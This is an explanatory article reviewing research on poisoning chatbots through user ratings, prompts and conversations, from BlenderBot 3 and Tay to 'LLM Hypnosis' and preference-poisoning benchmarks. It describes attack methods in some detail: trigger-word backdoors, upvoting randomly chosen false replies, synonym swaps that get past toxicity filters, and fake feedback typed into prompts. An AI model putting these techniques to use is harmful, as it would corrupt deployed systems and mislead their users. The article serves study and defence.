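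The team also asked paid crowdworkers to judge a sample of users' messages, with three people judging each message and the majority deciding. They rated 31% of the messages as poor and 42% of the poor ones as rude or inappropriate, or about 13% of the whole sample. Most of the other poor messages ignored what the bot had written or made no sense. People who sent one unsafe message were more likely to send others, so the rudeness was concentrated in a group that Shuster and colleagues called "troll" users.

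In *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023) later analysed 227,637 conversations from the first three and a half months. Crowdworkers judged about 7,200 of the users' messages and found a third of them poor and 10% inappropriate, slightly less rudeness than in the first sample. The team also classed about 26% of conversations as adversarial because an automatic safety filter had flagged more than 5% of their messages.

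That figure probably overstates the number of trolls. The average conversation had 23 messages, and two flagged messages were enough to classify a conversation of that length as adversarial. In conversations of fewer than 20 messages, one was enough. Someone who swore twice at the bot for forgetting their name would count as adversarial. Xu and colleagues describe the cut-off as relatively arbitrary.

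### Why a rude message is not a false rating

A filter for bad language would miss a troll who politely asks for the capital of Australia, gets the answer "Sydney", and clicks thumbs-up knowing that it's wrong. Another user might call the bot an idiot, get insulted in return, and click thumbs-down. That user's message was rude, but the rating is honest and useful.

The 13% figure counts rude messages, so it can't show how many ratings were false. *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (Ju, Xu and colleagues, 2022) tests methods of detecting trolls on messages from the same deployment, and notes that users had not labelled those messages.

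BlenderBot 3's ratings are better evidence, and they suggest that most hostile users didn't rate falsely. Users rated 3.1% of the bot's replies in adversarial conversations, compared with 5.0% in other conversations. They gave both thumbs-up and thumbs-down less often in adversarial conversations, and the difference was larger for thumbs-up.

The ratings they did give were informative. Xu and colleagues had crowdworkers judge both replies that users had rated and replies that they hadn't. The crowdworkers approved of 92% of the liked replies and 85% of the unrated ones in ordinary conversations, and 81% and 77% in adversarial conversations. If trolls had given most of the likes in adversarial conversations, the crowdworkers should have approved of the liked replies less often than the unrated ones. Dislikes were informative too, since crowdworkers approved of only 36% of the replies that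 users in adversarial conversations had marked as off topic. Xu and colleagues concluded that much of the feedback from these conversations may be genuine.

Some of the feedback may still have been false. In adversarial conversations, 19% of the likes went to replies that crowdworkers considered poor, compared with 8% in ordinary conversations. Trolls rewarding bad replies could explain part of this difference. But the bot's replies were also worse overall in adversarial conversations, and a user who enjoys trading crude jokes with a bot may sincerely like a reply that a crowdworker would reject.

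In the first analysis of the deployment, crowdworkers agreed with only 70% of users' likes and 79% of their dislikes. However, Shuster and colleagues counted a reply as disliked if any one of three crowdworkers disliked it. If each crowdworker independently objected to 10% of good replies, at least one of the three would object to 27% of them (1 − 0.9³), which would explain nearly all of the 30% disagreement over likes without any trolls. In the later analysis, which used a majority vote, crowdworkers approved of 90% of the replies users had liked.

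Xu and colleagues also compared what a bot learns from users' text with what it learns from their ratings. They trained a smaller version of BlenderBot 3 in several ways and used a reward model to estimate the share of its replies that were good. Training it to imitate everything users had typed lowered the share from 83% to 79%. For another version, they trained a reward model only on users' ratings, used it to sort the bot's past replies into good and bad, and trained the bot to favour the good ones. This raised the share to 90%.

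The comparison is a little unfair to the users' text, because the reward model that scored the results had learned partly from the same ratings, and because people write to a bot differently from how they want it to write to them. But a second measure, the overlap with replies written by members of the research lab, also fell when the bot was trained on the users' text and rose slightly when it was trained on their ratings. In this deployment, users' ratings were more useful for training the bot than the text they wrote.

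### A controlled version of the Tay story

Microsoft never disclosed how Tay's training worked, so outsiders can't calculate how much abuse it would have taken to change Tay. To study the question, Weeks, Cheruvu and colleagues (2023) built their own chatbots in *A First Look at Toxicity Injection Attacks on Open-domain Chatbots*. In their scenario, the developer regularly retrains a chatbot on what its users have written, much as with the self-feeding chatbot of 2019. The attacker runs automated accounts that send the bot abusive messages in conversation. The attacker controls only what these accounts write and can't see or alter the training.

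The team attacked two small models: DD-BART, trained on everyday English dialogues, and an early, much smaller version of BlenderBot, trained on conversations chosen to show empathy, knowledge and personality. Other chatbots played the ordinary users, because exposing real people to the attack would have raised ethical concerns. Each model took part in 24,000 conversations of ten turns, and the team then retrained five copies of it, each on a random half of the data.

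Weeks and colleagues varied the injection rate, the share of conversations into which the attacker inserted abuse, from 1% to 40%. In the main attack, the attacker sent abuse at every turn it had in those conversations. The poisoning ratio, the share of training examples that come from the attacker, was therefore at most about the same as the injection rate.

The attack generally worked best when the abuse came from a chatbot trained on toxic Reddit comments, probably because its insults fitted the conversation better than abusive tweets picked at random. The table shows the share of each model's replies that were toxic after one round of retraining on this material.

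| Injection rate | DD-BART, polite messages | DD-BART, toxic messages | BlenderBot, polite messages | BlenderBot, toxic messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0.6% | 0.04% | 0.6% |
| 1% | 0.1% | 9.6% | 0.2% | 4.6% |
| 10% | 3.4% | 37.8% | 2.7% | 24.4% |
| 30% | 22.0% | 60.5% | 7.6% | 40.1% |

At an injection rate of 1%, DD-BART gave toxic replies to only about one in 800 messages from polite users, but to about 10% of messages from abusive users. The true rates are probably higher, because the classifier that counted toxic replies caught only about two-thirds of the toxic text when the team tested it.

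The 10% row may be the most realistic for a public chatbot, since crowdworkers considered 10% to 13% of the messages to BlenderBot 3 rude or inappropriate, even without any known organised attack. If a developer had retrained one of these small models on such messages without filtering them, the model might have answered roughly 3% of polite messages with abuse. This estimate is rough because the crowdworkers may have counted some messages as inappropriate that the classifier would not label toxic.

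The attacker could also make the abuse depend on a trigger word, a technique called a backdoor. The attacker sent a harmless message containing the word, waited for the bot to answer, and then sent an insult, so that the model learned to follow the word with abuse. At an injection rate of 10%, DD-BART gave toxic replies to 75% of messages with the trigger word and to only 1.3% of polite messages without it. A developer who tested the model on ordinary messages might miss the problem. BlenderBot gave toxic replies to only 6% of messages with the trigger word, but this rose to 71% when the team switched to more repetitive insults. Repetitive insults are easier to catch, because a developer can search the training data for near-duplicates.

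Filtering the training data worked well against an attacker who made no effort to hide. At an injection rate of 30%, it cut the share of DD-BART's replies that were toxic from 22% to zero for polite messages, and from 61% to 6% for toxic ones. The attacker then replaced words with synonyms until a publicly available toxicity classifier no longer flagged the insults. Many of these insults also got past the developer's filter, and the share of toxic replies rose to 8% for polite messages and 37% for toxic ones.

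The experiment simulated its users, so it couldn't show whether real people would leave after the first insult or report the abusive accounts. Weeks and colleagues also studied conversations rather than accounts, and did not test whether a developer could identify and ban the attacker. They describe Tay as a real example of their attack, probably carried out by hand, but Microsoft has not confirmed that retraining on users' messages caused Tay's offensive tweets.

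In this experiment, the attacker wrote the sentences that the bot learned to imitate, and nobody rated anything. A troll who can only give a thumbs up or down can't supply such sentences.

### Has anyone confirmed a campaign of false ratings?

As of October 2026, no developer appears to have publicly confirmed that trolls changed a large deployed chatbot through false ratings. The GPT-4o update of April 2025 used thumbs data, but OpenAI described the effect of ordinary users' preferences. If the story about Croatian users is true, those users were harsh critics whose thumbs-down ratings may all have been sincere.

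The lack of confirmed cases is some evidence that campaigns to manipulate chatbots through user ratings are rare or ineffective. Chatbots have had rating buttons for years, Tay's users showed that many people enjoy corrupting a bot, and trolls tend to publicise their successes.

But it is weak evidence, because a campaign of false ratings would be hard to see from outside. Tay's tweets were public, and anyone could take a screenshot. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI, lists Tay as Incident 6 under a title that describes what it posted. Only the company receives ratings, and any effect of false ones appears weeks or months later in a model that has changed in many other ways. Even with full access to the training data, OpenAI needed months to trace its models' tendency to mention goblins to one of its own rewards.

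Even the trolls couldn't be sure that their ratings had changed a chatbot. A forum thread urging people to upvote bad answers would prove only that someone had tried, and strange new behavior in the next version of the model could be a coincidence. To confirm the link, the company would have to trace the ratings to coordinated accounts and retrain the model without them. Outsiders would learn of the link only if the company published the result, which would also show other trolls that the method works. A company that removed the false ratings before training would have little reason to announce the attempt.

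## Can someone who can only rate replies teach a model something false?

Researchers have taught models false claims this way in the laboratory, though the claims showed up far more often in multiple-choice tests than in free answers. The main evidence is *LLM Hypnosis*, which Hilel and colleagues at MIT and IBM posted in July 2025. They claimed that a single user who can only write prompts and rate replies up or down can change what a model tells everyone. They later revised the paper for a workshop at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, adding open-ended tests and a second training method. These additions make the claim look weaker, except where the attacker wants the model to write insecure code.

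### Why ratings looked harmless

Hilel and colleagues give several reasons why people had considered it safe to train on users' ratings. Many people's ratings go into one pool, so any one person's should count for little. Users can rate only what the model wrote, so they can't add text of their own. Research had also mostly found that preference tuning had shallow effects. The tuning changed a model's tone, style and readiness to refuse, but seemed to leave its factual knowledge alone.

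In an earlier paper, *On the Exploitability of Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, Wang, Wu and colleagues studied a dishonest annotator who flips rankings to make the model write longer replies. Other researchers had made models speak more favourably of a chosen subject, but they assumed an attacker who could write the replies in the training data, which a chatbot user can't do.

### How an upvote can plant a claim

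Suppose an attacker wants a chatbot to tell people that a wag is an animal in the African jungle, though no such animal exists. If the attacker simply asks what a wag is, the chatbot will almost never give that answer, so the attacker has nothing to upvote. The attacker therefore writes a prompt that contains both the false statement and an honest one, and tells the model to pick between them at random. Whenever the model picks the false one, the attacker clicks thumbs-up.

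Having the model choose at random between a false reply and an honest one works better than ordering it to repeat the falsehood. Suppose these are the only two possible replies and the model gives the false one with probability p. The attacker can upvote the false reply only when it appears, which happens in a fraction p of attempts. Each upvote widens the gap between the two replies in proportion to 1 − p, because a reply that is already nearly certain can't become much more likely. The average push per attempt is therefore proportional to p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 50%, 0.09 when p is 10%, and about 0.01 when p is 99%. The push is largest when the model is equally likely to give either reply, and the attacker can double it by also downvoting the honest reply.

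So far the attacker has only changed how the model answers an odd prompt. But the model uses the same weights for every prompt, so a change that makes "a wag is a jungle animal" more likely after the odd prompt also makes it somewhat more likely after a plain question about wags. The more alike the two prompts are, the more of the change carries over, so one version of the attack adds the plain question to the end of the odd prompt.

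An invented animal also suits the attacker because no helper has ever rated a reply about it. KTO, the training method used in most of these experiments, can give almost no weight to a rating that contradicts what helpers have firmly taught the model, but this protection doesn't apply when they have taught it nothing about the subject.

The first step can work on commercial models. On their workshop poster, Hilel and colleagues report that OpenAI's GPT-5 gave the false reply to such prompts 43% of the time, compared with 47% for the open model Qwen 2.5 and 68% for Zephyr-7B, also an open model. Nobody outside OpenAI could take the next step of training GPT-5 on the resulting thumbs-up ratings.

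### The experiment

The team ran the whole attack on Zephyr-7B, a chatbot model with 7 billion weights, which is small by current standards. The revised work includes a second open model of that size, but the reported results come from Zephyr. In most training sets, 200 of the 2,000 rated replies came from the attacker.

No real users took part. A script assigned the attacker's ratings, and the helpers' ratings came from UltraFeedback, a public collection of prompts with judged replies. Zephyr's original developers had already trained it on UltraFeedback, so Hilel and colleagues expected these ratings to change it very little. That makes it easier to attribute any change to the attacker, but it is unrealistic because real helpers' ratings would also change the model in various ways, sometimes countering the attacker's influence.

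The team trained the model with KTO, in a single pass that took less than an hour on one high-end processor. They then tested it with multiple-choice questions, such as which of two statements about wags was correct. They calculated how probable each statement was as the model's answer, without having it write one, and counted the attack as successful on that question if the false statement was more probable.

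Before the attack, the false statement about the invented animal won 5% of the time. After 200 upvotes it won 51% of the time, or 65% if the attacker had added the plain question to the prompt. Hilel and colleagues also simulated an attacker who could write training examples directly, which raised the figure to 97%. Even the better version of the attack through prompts and ratings therefore had about two thirds of that effect.

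The basic attack raised the score from 5% to 51%, which is about what a model with no preference between the two statements would score. The attack removed the model's tendency to pick the honest answer without giving it a clear tendency to pick the false one. The 65% figure is better evidence that the model learned the claim.

Some of the effect may also come from familiarity with particular sentences. The team's published settings use the same file of invented facts for training and testing, so some of the test's false statements could have appeared word for word in training. A stricter test would use only new wordings, or ask about something that follows from the claim, such as whether a wag could survive in the Arctic.

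### False financial news

The team next tried four false headlines about real subjects: that Apple had cancelled production of the iPhone 17, that the S&P 500 share index had fallen 9% in a day, that the Federal Reserve had raised interest rates by 1.5 percentage points at an emergency meeting, and that US unemployment had jumped to 10.4%.

In the revised paper, the model chose the false headlines on 80.7% of the multiple-choice questions after the attack, up from 34% before it. The poster gives 86.7% for what appears to be the same kind of test. Both figures show a large effect. The 2025 version used 240 training runs for each mix of false and ordinary ratings, 60 per headline. Repeating the runs reduces the risk that the result came from luck in training, but these four headlines may be unusually easy to plant.

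The untouched model picked the false headline an oddly high 34% of the time, which Hilel and colleagues attribute to using a small, weak model that often makes things up. A stronger model might pick it less often at first and be harder to change. But it might also learn faster from a few examples, as larger models often do, so it isn't obvious which model would be easier to teach something false.

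### Why free answers were different

People usually ask a chatbot open-ended questions, such as what something is, and rarely ask it to choose between two prepared statements. The revised paper also tested such questions, and at ordinary volumes of poisoned data neither the invented facts nor the false news carried over to the answers. The rate reached 16% only when the training set contained 10,000 ratings, 5,000 of them from the attacker. The poster gives 11% for the invented animal and 8% for the false news, also at large volumes.

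The two kinds of test can disagree this much because one compares two statements and the other compares a statement with everything the model could write. Suppose that, when asked what a wag is, an untouched model gives a particular honest answer 2 times in 10,000 and the jungle-animal answer once in 10,000. Both numbers are small because a reply can be worded in so many ways. Training then triples the chance of the jungle-animal answer. That answer is now more likely than the honest one, so the score for the multiple-choice question goes from complete failure to complete success. In free conversation, the model still gives the jungle-animal answer only 3 times in 10,000.

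The training also differed between the two tests. For the open-ended tests, Hilel and colleagues cut the learning rate, which sets how much each update changes the weights, to a fifth of its earlier value and made three passes through the data instead of one. They did this partly to keep the model from collapsing, which usually means writing repetitive or broken text. Some of the gap may therefore come from gentler training rather than the form of the question.

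It also raises a doubt about the multiple-choice results. If the stronger settings tended to break the model's writing, a company that used them would probably notice and not release the model. The team did check whether the attack harmed general ability, and scores on a short exam called TinyMMLU stayed near 60%, compared with 63% before. But TinyMMLU is also multiple choice, so a model could do well on it and still write badly.

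Another model, GPT-4o, scored each open-ended answer. It gave up to 0.7 points for repeating a planted claim and up to 0.3 for subtler signs of influence, such as unexplained negativity about the subject. An answer counted as poisoned at 0.4 or above, so the subtler signs alone were not enough. This rule is sensible for measuring planted claims, but it would miss an attack that only made the model vaguely negative about Apple.

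A rate of 16% would be a serious failure in a public chatbot, since about one in six people who asked would get the falsehood. But the attacker had to supply half of all the ratings to reach that rate. On a popular service, a lone troll couldn't plausibly supply that many, and even an organised group would struggle.

### Insecure code carried over

The attack worked much better at teaching a bad programming habit. Programs that contact a website normally check the site's certificate to confirm they have reached the real server. A programmer can switch this check off with one short setting, but then someone on the same network can read or alter the traffic. Hilel and colleagues had the simulated attacker upvote code that switched the check off and downvote code that left it on. Their example was a connection to Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange, where an intercepted message could cost the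 user money.

In the 2025 version, the model chose the insecure code in 53% of the multiple-choice questions, up from 0–3%. The attacker had supplied 2,000 of the 5,000 ratings, a much larger share than in the wag experiment. In the revised paper, the insecure setting appeared in 60% of open-ended answers. This open-ended result is the strongest in either version because the model wrote the code itself and the team could search for the setting instead of relying on a judge's opinion.

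There are three likely reasons why code was easier. The model's original training text surely included this setting many times but never mentioned jungle wags. The insecure answer differs from the usual one by only a few characters, so the attacker only had to change a small part of a reply that the model already tended to write. The odd prompt also contained an ordinary request for code, so it resembled what a real programmer would ask. Testing the attack on an unfamiliar programming flaw, or on a false fact that appears in the original training text, would help to separate these explanations.

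The experiment covered only one flaw, which a company could easily catch before a release by running the same automatic search that the team used to count successes. A subtler flaw could be harder to find, but the attacker would still need the model to write it some of the time.

### Does the number of false ratings matter, or their share?

Hilel and colleagues argue that the absolute number of false ratings matters more than their share of all ratings. If the share mattered more, a popular chatbot would be fairly safe from one person, because millions of honest ratings would dilute the false ones. In their main experiments, they varied the numbers of false and ordinary ratings separately, and found that adding ordinary ratings did not neutralise the attack.

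Their own figures show some dilution, though. With 2,000 ordinary ratings, adding 1,000 false ones raised the success rate from about 27% to 85%, a gain of 58 percentage points. With 10,000 ordinary ratings, adding the same number of false ones raised it from 32% to 73%, a gain of 41 points. Although the attacker's share of the ratings fell from 33% to 9%, the gain fell by just under a third.

*PoisonBench* (2024) tested 21 models against an attacker who can alter the training data. It found a log-linear relationship between the poisoning ratio and the effect, meaning that each halving of the ratio reduces the effect by about the same amount. This could reconcile the two findings, because such an effect shrinks slowly at first and can look almost independent of the ratio over a narrow range.

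At the size of a real product, it matters whether the effect depends on the share of false ratings or their number. The two headline results are too few to fit a curve, but if the gain were log-linear in the attacker's share, it would reach zero at about 0.4%. A thousand false ratings would then do nothing in a training set of a million, the size Meta used for its hearts. If only the number mattered, they would still have most of their effect. The 2025 experiments can't settle the question because their largest set of ordinary ratings was 10,000.

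Dilution also depends on what the other ratings are about. Most of the ordinary ratings in these experiments had nothing to do with the headlines, so they didn't contradict the attacker. Hilel and colleagues suggest on their poster that harmless ratings even help the planted behaviour spread to ordinary questions. Real users often ask about the Federal Reserve, and some of them would give a thumbs-down to a false answer. A thousand such ratings might protect a model better than a million about recipes. Users are unlikely to correct the chatbot about wags, so obscure subjects are better targets, but the damage is limited because few people will ask about them.

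### The training method matters

The first version of the paper used only KTO. For the revision, the team repeated the basic experiments with DPO, using the same model and data and settings as similar as possible. The effects were 11% and 5%, much weaker than with KTO. Hilel and colleagues nonetheless call the results comparable, and their ICLR abstract concludes that the vulnerability does not depend on the method.

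That is true only in that neither method eliminated the effect. If a company could make an attack several times weaker by changing its training method, the choice of method would be an important part of its defence. However, a thumbs button produces the single ratings that KTO uses, so a company that wants to train on them directly has a practical reason to choose KTO, the more vulnerable method.

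Neither version tested training through a separate reward model, the method Meta used with its hearts, even though the revised title refers to RLHF. A reward model would give the attacker another problem. KTO trains directly on the reply that the attacker upvoted, including the false sentence. A reward model might learn to give that sentence a high score, but the chatbot would still have to write it during training before the score could reinforce it. If training used only ordinary questions, the chatbot might never mention jungle wags. If the company also reused the attacker's odd prompts, the falsehood would come up about half the time, and the attack might work again. An experiment with both sets of prompts would show how much the choice of prompts matters.

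### What "a single user" would have to do

The claim that one user is enough is fair for the small experiment with 200 upvotes. At GPT-5's rate of 43%, collecting 200 false replies would take about 465 attempts. A patient person could do that in a few evenings, or faster with a script if the company didn't block it. The code experiment used ten times as many false ratings, and the 16% result for open-ended answers used 25 times as many.

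These counts also assume that every false rating enters the training set. If a company trains on one rated conversation in ten, the attacker needs ten times as many ratings. The attack would look suspicious to anyone who searched for repeated text, because hundreds of conversations would ask the chatbot to choose between the same two sentences.

Hilel and colleagues acknowledge that companies may already filter out such attacks, and say they contacted major providers about the problem. No provider seems to have responded publicly, and nobody appears to have independently replicated the attack yet. A company could safely test the attack on itself. Its staff could invent a harmless animal, use ordinary accounts to upvote claims about it, and let the data team process the ratings as usual. If the next version of the chatbot described the animal and a copy trained without those ratings did not,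 the attack would have worked on a real system.

### Attacks that need only prompts

An attacker may not even need to rate replies. *The Dark Side of Human Feedback* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2024) studies a user who only sends prompts. In the last phase of RLHF, where a reward model scores the chatbot's answers, the prompts can come from users. The attacker looks for prompts that lead to abusive answers that the reward model mistakenly scores as good, which has the same effect as a false rating. Each prompt includes a chosen name, such as a politician's, so that the chatbot learns to be abusive when that name comes up.

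The team used small public models as stand-ins for the company's to find such prompts. One method selected existing sentences that produced abusive but highly scored answers. The other added a computed string of text that made the model likely to repeat an abusive sentence from the prompt. The team then trained Meta's 7-billion-weight Llama 2 model on data with different shares of these prompts. They tested it on 700 abusive comments, with and without the politician's name, and used a classifier to score the replies for toxicity. The table gives the average scores for the second method.

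| Share of attacker's prompts | Toxicity without the name | Toxicity with the name |
|---|---|---|
| None (model before training) | 0.079 | 0.074 |
| 1% | 0.078 | 0.254 |
| 5% | 0.131 | 0.179 |
| 10% | 0.134 | 0.184 |
| 20% | 0.129 | 0.232 |
| 50% | 0.139 | 0.217 |

At 1% of the training prompts, the name more than tripled the toxicity of the replies. Chen and colleagues estimate that two to ten people could supply that many prompts, based on how much the average user contributed to InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT. In the smallest training set, which had 4,000 prompts, 1% is 40 prompts.

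But the effect was strongest with the fewest attacker's prompts, which is strange because more of them should teach the link between the name and the abuse at least as well. This may mean that results vary a lot between training runs, in which case the 1% figure could be partly luck. Several runs with each number of prompts would show whether it was.

The results for older and smaller models were uneven too. In a model with 2.7 billion weights that the team trained on everyday dialogue, the attack raised toxicity after the name from 0.056 to 0.252, while randomly chosen sentences containing the name raised it only to 0.130. In a model about half that size, the random sentences produced 0.256, more than either of the carefully designed attacks. Chen and colleagues conclude that such an attack is "potentially inevitable" wherever companies train on users' prompts, which goes well beyond their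 evidence. The attack depends on mistakes by the reward model, and their reward models were small classifiers of toxicity or sentiment, which are probably easier to fool than a large company's.

This attack teaches the model to be nasty in a certain context, but doesn't teach it any false facts. It is still relevant to a company that ignores its users' ratings, because the company may be reusing the users' prompts.

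### Ratings typed into the prompt

Some systems improve a chatbot by rewriting the instructions in its system prompt instead of changing its weights. A language model reads a batch of conversations and their scores, then proposes better instructions. In *Are My Optimized Prompts Compromised?*, Zhao, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) tested how easily a hostile user could manipulate this process. They used GPT-4.1 both as the chatbot and to rewrite its instructions, and measured how often the chatbot complied with harmful requests.

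Harmful requests alone did no damage under the default scoring. The chatbot complied with 7% of the test requests at the start and at most 5% afterwards, because the rewritten instructions told it to be more careful. When the attacker controlled the scores and rewarded harmful answers, compliance rose to as much as 54%. GPT-5.1, a newer model, started at 1% and reached 24% under the same attack.

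Ordinary users can't control the scores, so Zhao and colleagues also tried an easier attack. The attacker typed fake positive feedback at the end of a harmful request, and the model that rewrote the instructions treated it as a real score. Compliance rose to 30%. With fake feedback in only 10% of the training requests, it rose from 8% to 18%. They ran each experiment once and reported the worst point in 50 rounds of rewriting, so a company that stopped at another round could end up with a safer chatbot.

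The trick works because the model receives the user's words and the scores as one stretch of text. When the team marked off the user's part and warned that any feedback inside it might not be genuine, the worst result fell from 30% to 15%. A thumbs button avoids the confusion if the company stores the click separately from the conversation, but a system that infers satisfaction from what users type doesn't keep the two apart.

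## How many hostile ratings does it take?

A few hundred false ratings might change a chatbot's answer to a rare question, while tens of thousands spread over every subject might change nothing. People who consider ratings safe usually argue that millions of honest ratings will outweigh a few hostile ones, which is true if trolls rate all kinds of replies but may not be if they all rate the same one.

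### When trolls rate everything

Suppose 80% of users honestly like a reply, but a share e of all ratings comes from trolls who click the opposite of what they think. The helpers who like the reply contribute 0.8(1 − e) approvals, and the trolls who dislike it add 0.2e:

observed approval = 0.8(1 − e) + 0.2e = 0.8 − 0.6e

If trolls who reverse their honest ratings supply 5% of all ratings, approval of a reply that 80% of users like drops to 77%. Approval of a worse reply that 60% of users like drops to 59%, so the better reply still wins. In general, if these trolls supply a fraction e of the ratings, they multiply the approval gap between any two replies by 1 − 2e. The gap closes only when they supply half the ratings, and beyond that the order reverses.

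A smaller gap is still harder to tell from chance. The number of ratings needed to detect it grows roughly as 1/(1 − 2e)², so it takes 23% more ratings when e is 5% and 2.8 times as many when e is 20%. A company with millions of ratings has enough to do this on common subjects.

Even this much damage also takes trolls some effort, because they must judge each reply before clicking the opposite rating. A troll who clicks at random agrees with the helpers half the time, so two random clickers do as much damage as one careful troll. A troll who gives every reply a thumbs-down lowers all their approval rates in the same proportion, so their order doesn't change.

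Random errors in real training data do little harm either. *SAFER* (2025) reversed between 0.5% and 5% of the judgements used to train a reward model. Random reversals barely changed the model's results on tests of safety and general chat. Reversing comparisons linked to safety made the model worse at judging safety, while its chat results stayed about the same at some of these levels. The damage depended on which judgements were reversed as well as how many.

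### When trolls rate one answer

A training set of a million ratings might include only 200 for the correct answer to a rare question, such as whether two unusual medicines are safe to take together. Of these, 160 are approvals, or 80%. If a group of trolls then adds 300 downvotes, approval falls to 160 out of 500, or 32%. The trolls have supplied only 0.03% of all the ratings but 60% of those for this answer, and honest ratings on other topics do nothing to offset them.

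If the question were popular and its answer had 20,000 honest ratings, the same 300 downvotes would lower approval only from 80% to 79%. The trolls would need 30,000 downvotes to bring it down to 32%. So honest ratings can dilute the trolls' downvotes on one question but not on another in the same training set.

Even 32% may not be low enough for the trolls, because the chatbot will still favour the correct answer if the alternatives score worse. Suppose a false answer also has 200 honest ratings, of which 40 are approvals, or 20%. The trolls would need more than 600 downvotes to push the correct answer below 20%. They need fewer votes if they also upvote the false answer. With 120 downvotes for the correct answer and 120 upvotes for the false one, each has 160 approvals out of 320, and one more vote on each side puts the false answer ahead. To upvote the false answer, the trolls must first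 get the chatbot to give it, and Hillel and colleagues designed prompts for that purpose.

This arithmetic treats each question separately, but a reward model also learns from ratings of answers to similar questions. Helpers' ratings of answers about other medicines might teach it to prefer cautious answers, so the trolls might need more than 300 downvotes. If the subject is so obscure that answers to similar questions have no honest ratings, the trolls might need fewer, and the damage could spread to those questions too.

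A mathematical result for a simplified form of DPO supports the same idea. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, considered an attacker who reverses existing judgements to make training produce a particular model. In their setting, each comparison pushes the model's weights in some direction, and training settles where the pushes cancel out. Reversing one judgement changes the total push by a fixed amount, which is never more than 2β. If the honest data would push the model away from the attacker's target with force g, then

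number of reversals ≥ g / (2β)

The force g is a sum over the whole training set, but honest comparisons increase it only if the attacker's target contradicts them. A few thousand such comparisons can therefore raise the minimum number of hostile ratings, even though a million unrelated ones would not. The attacker may need many more ratings than this minimum, because the available comparisons may not push in useful directions. Finding the smallest set that works is also computationally hard in general.

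### Experiments from 2023 and 2024

Several teams have poisoned preference data to see how much of it an attacker must corrupt. Work from 2023 showed that an attacker can make a model give harmful replies whenever a secret word appears, by adding that word to prompts and marking the harmful replies as better.

Four studies from this period gave their attackers different powers. *RLHFPoison* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2023), a later title for the study of the annotator who wants longer replies, let the attacker change only the judgements. *Best-of-Venom* (Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues, 2024) let the attacker add whole comparisons, including the replies. *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?* (Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) studied reversed judgements under DPO, with and without a trigger in the prompt. In *PoisonBench*, the attacker used a trigger and rewrote the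 preferred replies. The table gives the main result of each study.

| Study | What the attacker could do | Share of data poisoned | Aim | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | See all comparisons and reverse chosen judgements | 5% | Longer replies | Longer than the clean model's reply for 73% of prompts |
| Baumgärtner and colleagues | Add comparisons with replies of the attacker's choice | 1% or 4.6% | Praise or criticism of a company or group | 18 of 24 attempts succeeded |
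| Pathmanathan and colleagues | See all comparisons, add a trigger and reverse chosen judgements | 0.5% | Harmful replies after the trigger | Harmfulness of 3.4 out of 5, compared with 2.3 for random choices |
| *PoisonBench* | Add a trigger and rewrite preferred replies | 3% | Mention of a chosen name after the trigger | Mentions rose by 1 to 82 percentage points, depending on the model |

These percentages don't show how many hostile ratings a troll would need. A troll can't see the other ratings, pick the most useful comparisons from the whole training set, or rewrite replies, but can write prompts, which the attacker in *RLHFPoison* couldn't do.

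That attacker's ability to choose which comparisons to reverse made a large difference. Wang and colleagues took comparisons that the shorter reply had won, discarded those whose reversal would most disturb a clean reward model, and reversed the remaining ones with the greatest difference in length. The average reply grew from 63 to 86 tokens. When they picked at random from the comparisons that a shorter reply had won, the average grew to only 74 tokens, and replies were longer than the clean model's for 57% of prompts. Random selection also raised the share of harmful replies more, from 7.4% to 13.7%, compared with 9.9% for careful selection. Even the careful attacker had to reverse about 16,500 of the dataset's roughly 330,000 judgements.

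Baumgärtner and colleagues got stronger effects with less data, but their attacker could supply the exact replies. They added 3,500 comparisons to one dataset of 349,000 and 2,000 to another of 44,000 to make a chatbot praise or criticize targets such as Coca-Cola, Pfizer and refugees. Praise was easier to produce than criticism. After three rounds of training, praise appeared in at least 95% of replies in 10 of 12 cases, even when the question had nothing to do with the target. Criticism stayed at or below 3% of replies in five of 12 cases.

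Their attack also influenced the chatbot in two ways. The poisoned replies trained the reward model to score such replies highly, and they served as examples for the chatbot to imitate before the scoring began. False ratings that only train a reward model don't have the second effect. Baumgärtner and colleagues infer from the pattern of their results that poisoning only the reward model would probably work only if the clean chatbot already mentioned the target in more than about 5% of its replies. A chatbot might mention Shell that often when people ask about oil companies, but not when they ask about bread.

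The smallest ratio in the table comes from Pathmanathan and colleagues, who poisoned 0.5% of the data, or about 212 of 42,537 comparisons. They first trained a copy of the model on clean data, then reversed the comparisons in which that copy most strongly favoured the better reply. After five passes through the data, GPT-4 rated the poisoned model's replies 3.42 for harmfulness on average, about the same as when the team poisoned eight times as much data (4%) at random. This result depended on repetition. After only two passes, the chosen 0.5% scored 2.09, close to the 1.99 for a random 0.5%. On a second measure, which used a reward model as the judge, the chosen 0.5% remained weaker than the random 4% even after five passes.

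The trigger mattered even more than the choice of comparisons. Without one, Pathmanathan and colleagues had to reverse 25% of the data to match the effect of reversing 50% at random. A troll who wants harmful replies to everyone's ordinary questions faces something closer to this case. They also found that a lower β made the model more vulnerable, which fits the rule that a low β lets training move a model further. (In the bound from Yang and colleagues, a lower β weakens each reversal, but it weakens the honest comparisons' push as well.)

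Practising on a public model wouldn't help a troll much in choosing comparisons for a private one. In the study, the most useful comparisons for Llama 2 had almost no overlap with those for the other two models, Mistral and Gemma. Mistral and Gemma shared 22% of their most useful 0.5% of comparisons.

### Why an odd trigger is cheap

The published version of *PoisonBench* covers 22 models, which varied widely in their response to the same poisoning ratio. Averaged over four planted names, mentions after the trigger rose by 0.7 percentage points in Yi-1.5-9B and by 82 points in Qwen-1.5-14B. Larger models were not reliably more resistant. In the Qwen 2.5 family, the increase was 8 points for the smallest model, 78 for the model with 14 billion weights, and 54 for the largest, which has 32 billion.

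The choice of trigger could matter as much as the choice of model. With 3% of the data poisoned to make Llama 3 8B mention Tesla, the trigger "SUDO", a computer command that rarely appears in ordinary conversation, raised mentions by 97 points. "What do you think?" raised them by only 6 points, and "please" worked about as badly.

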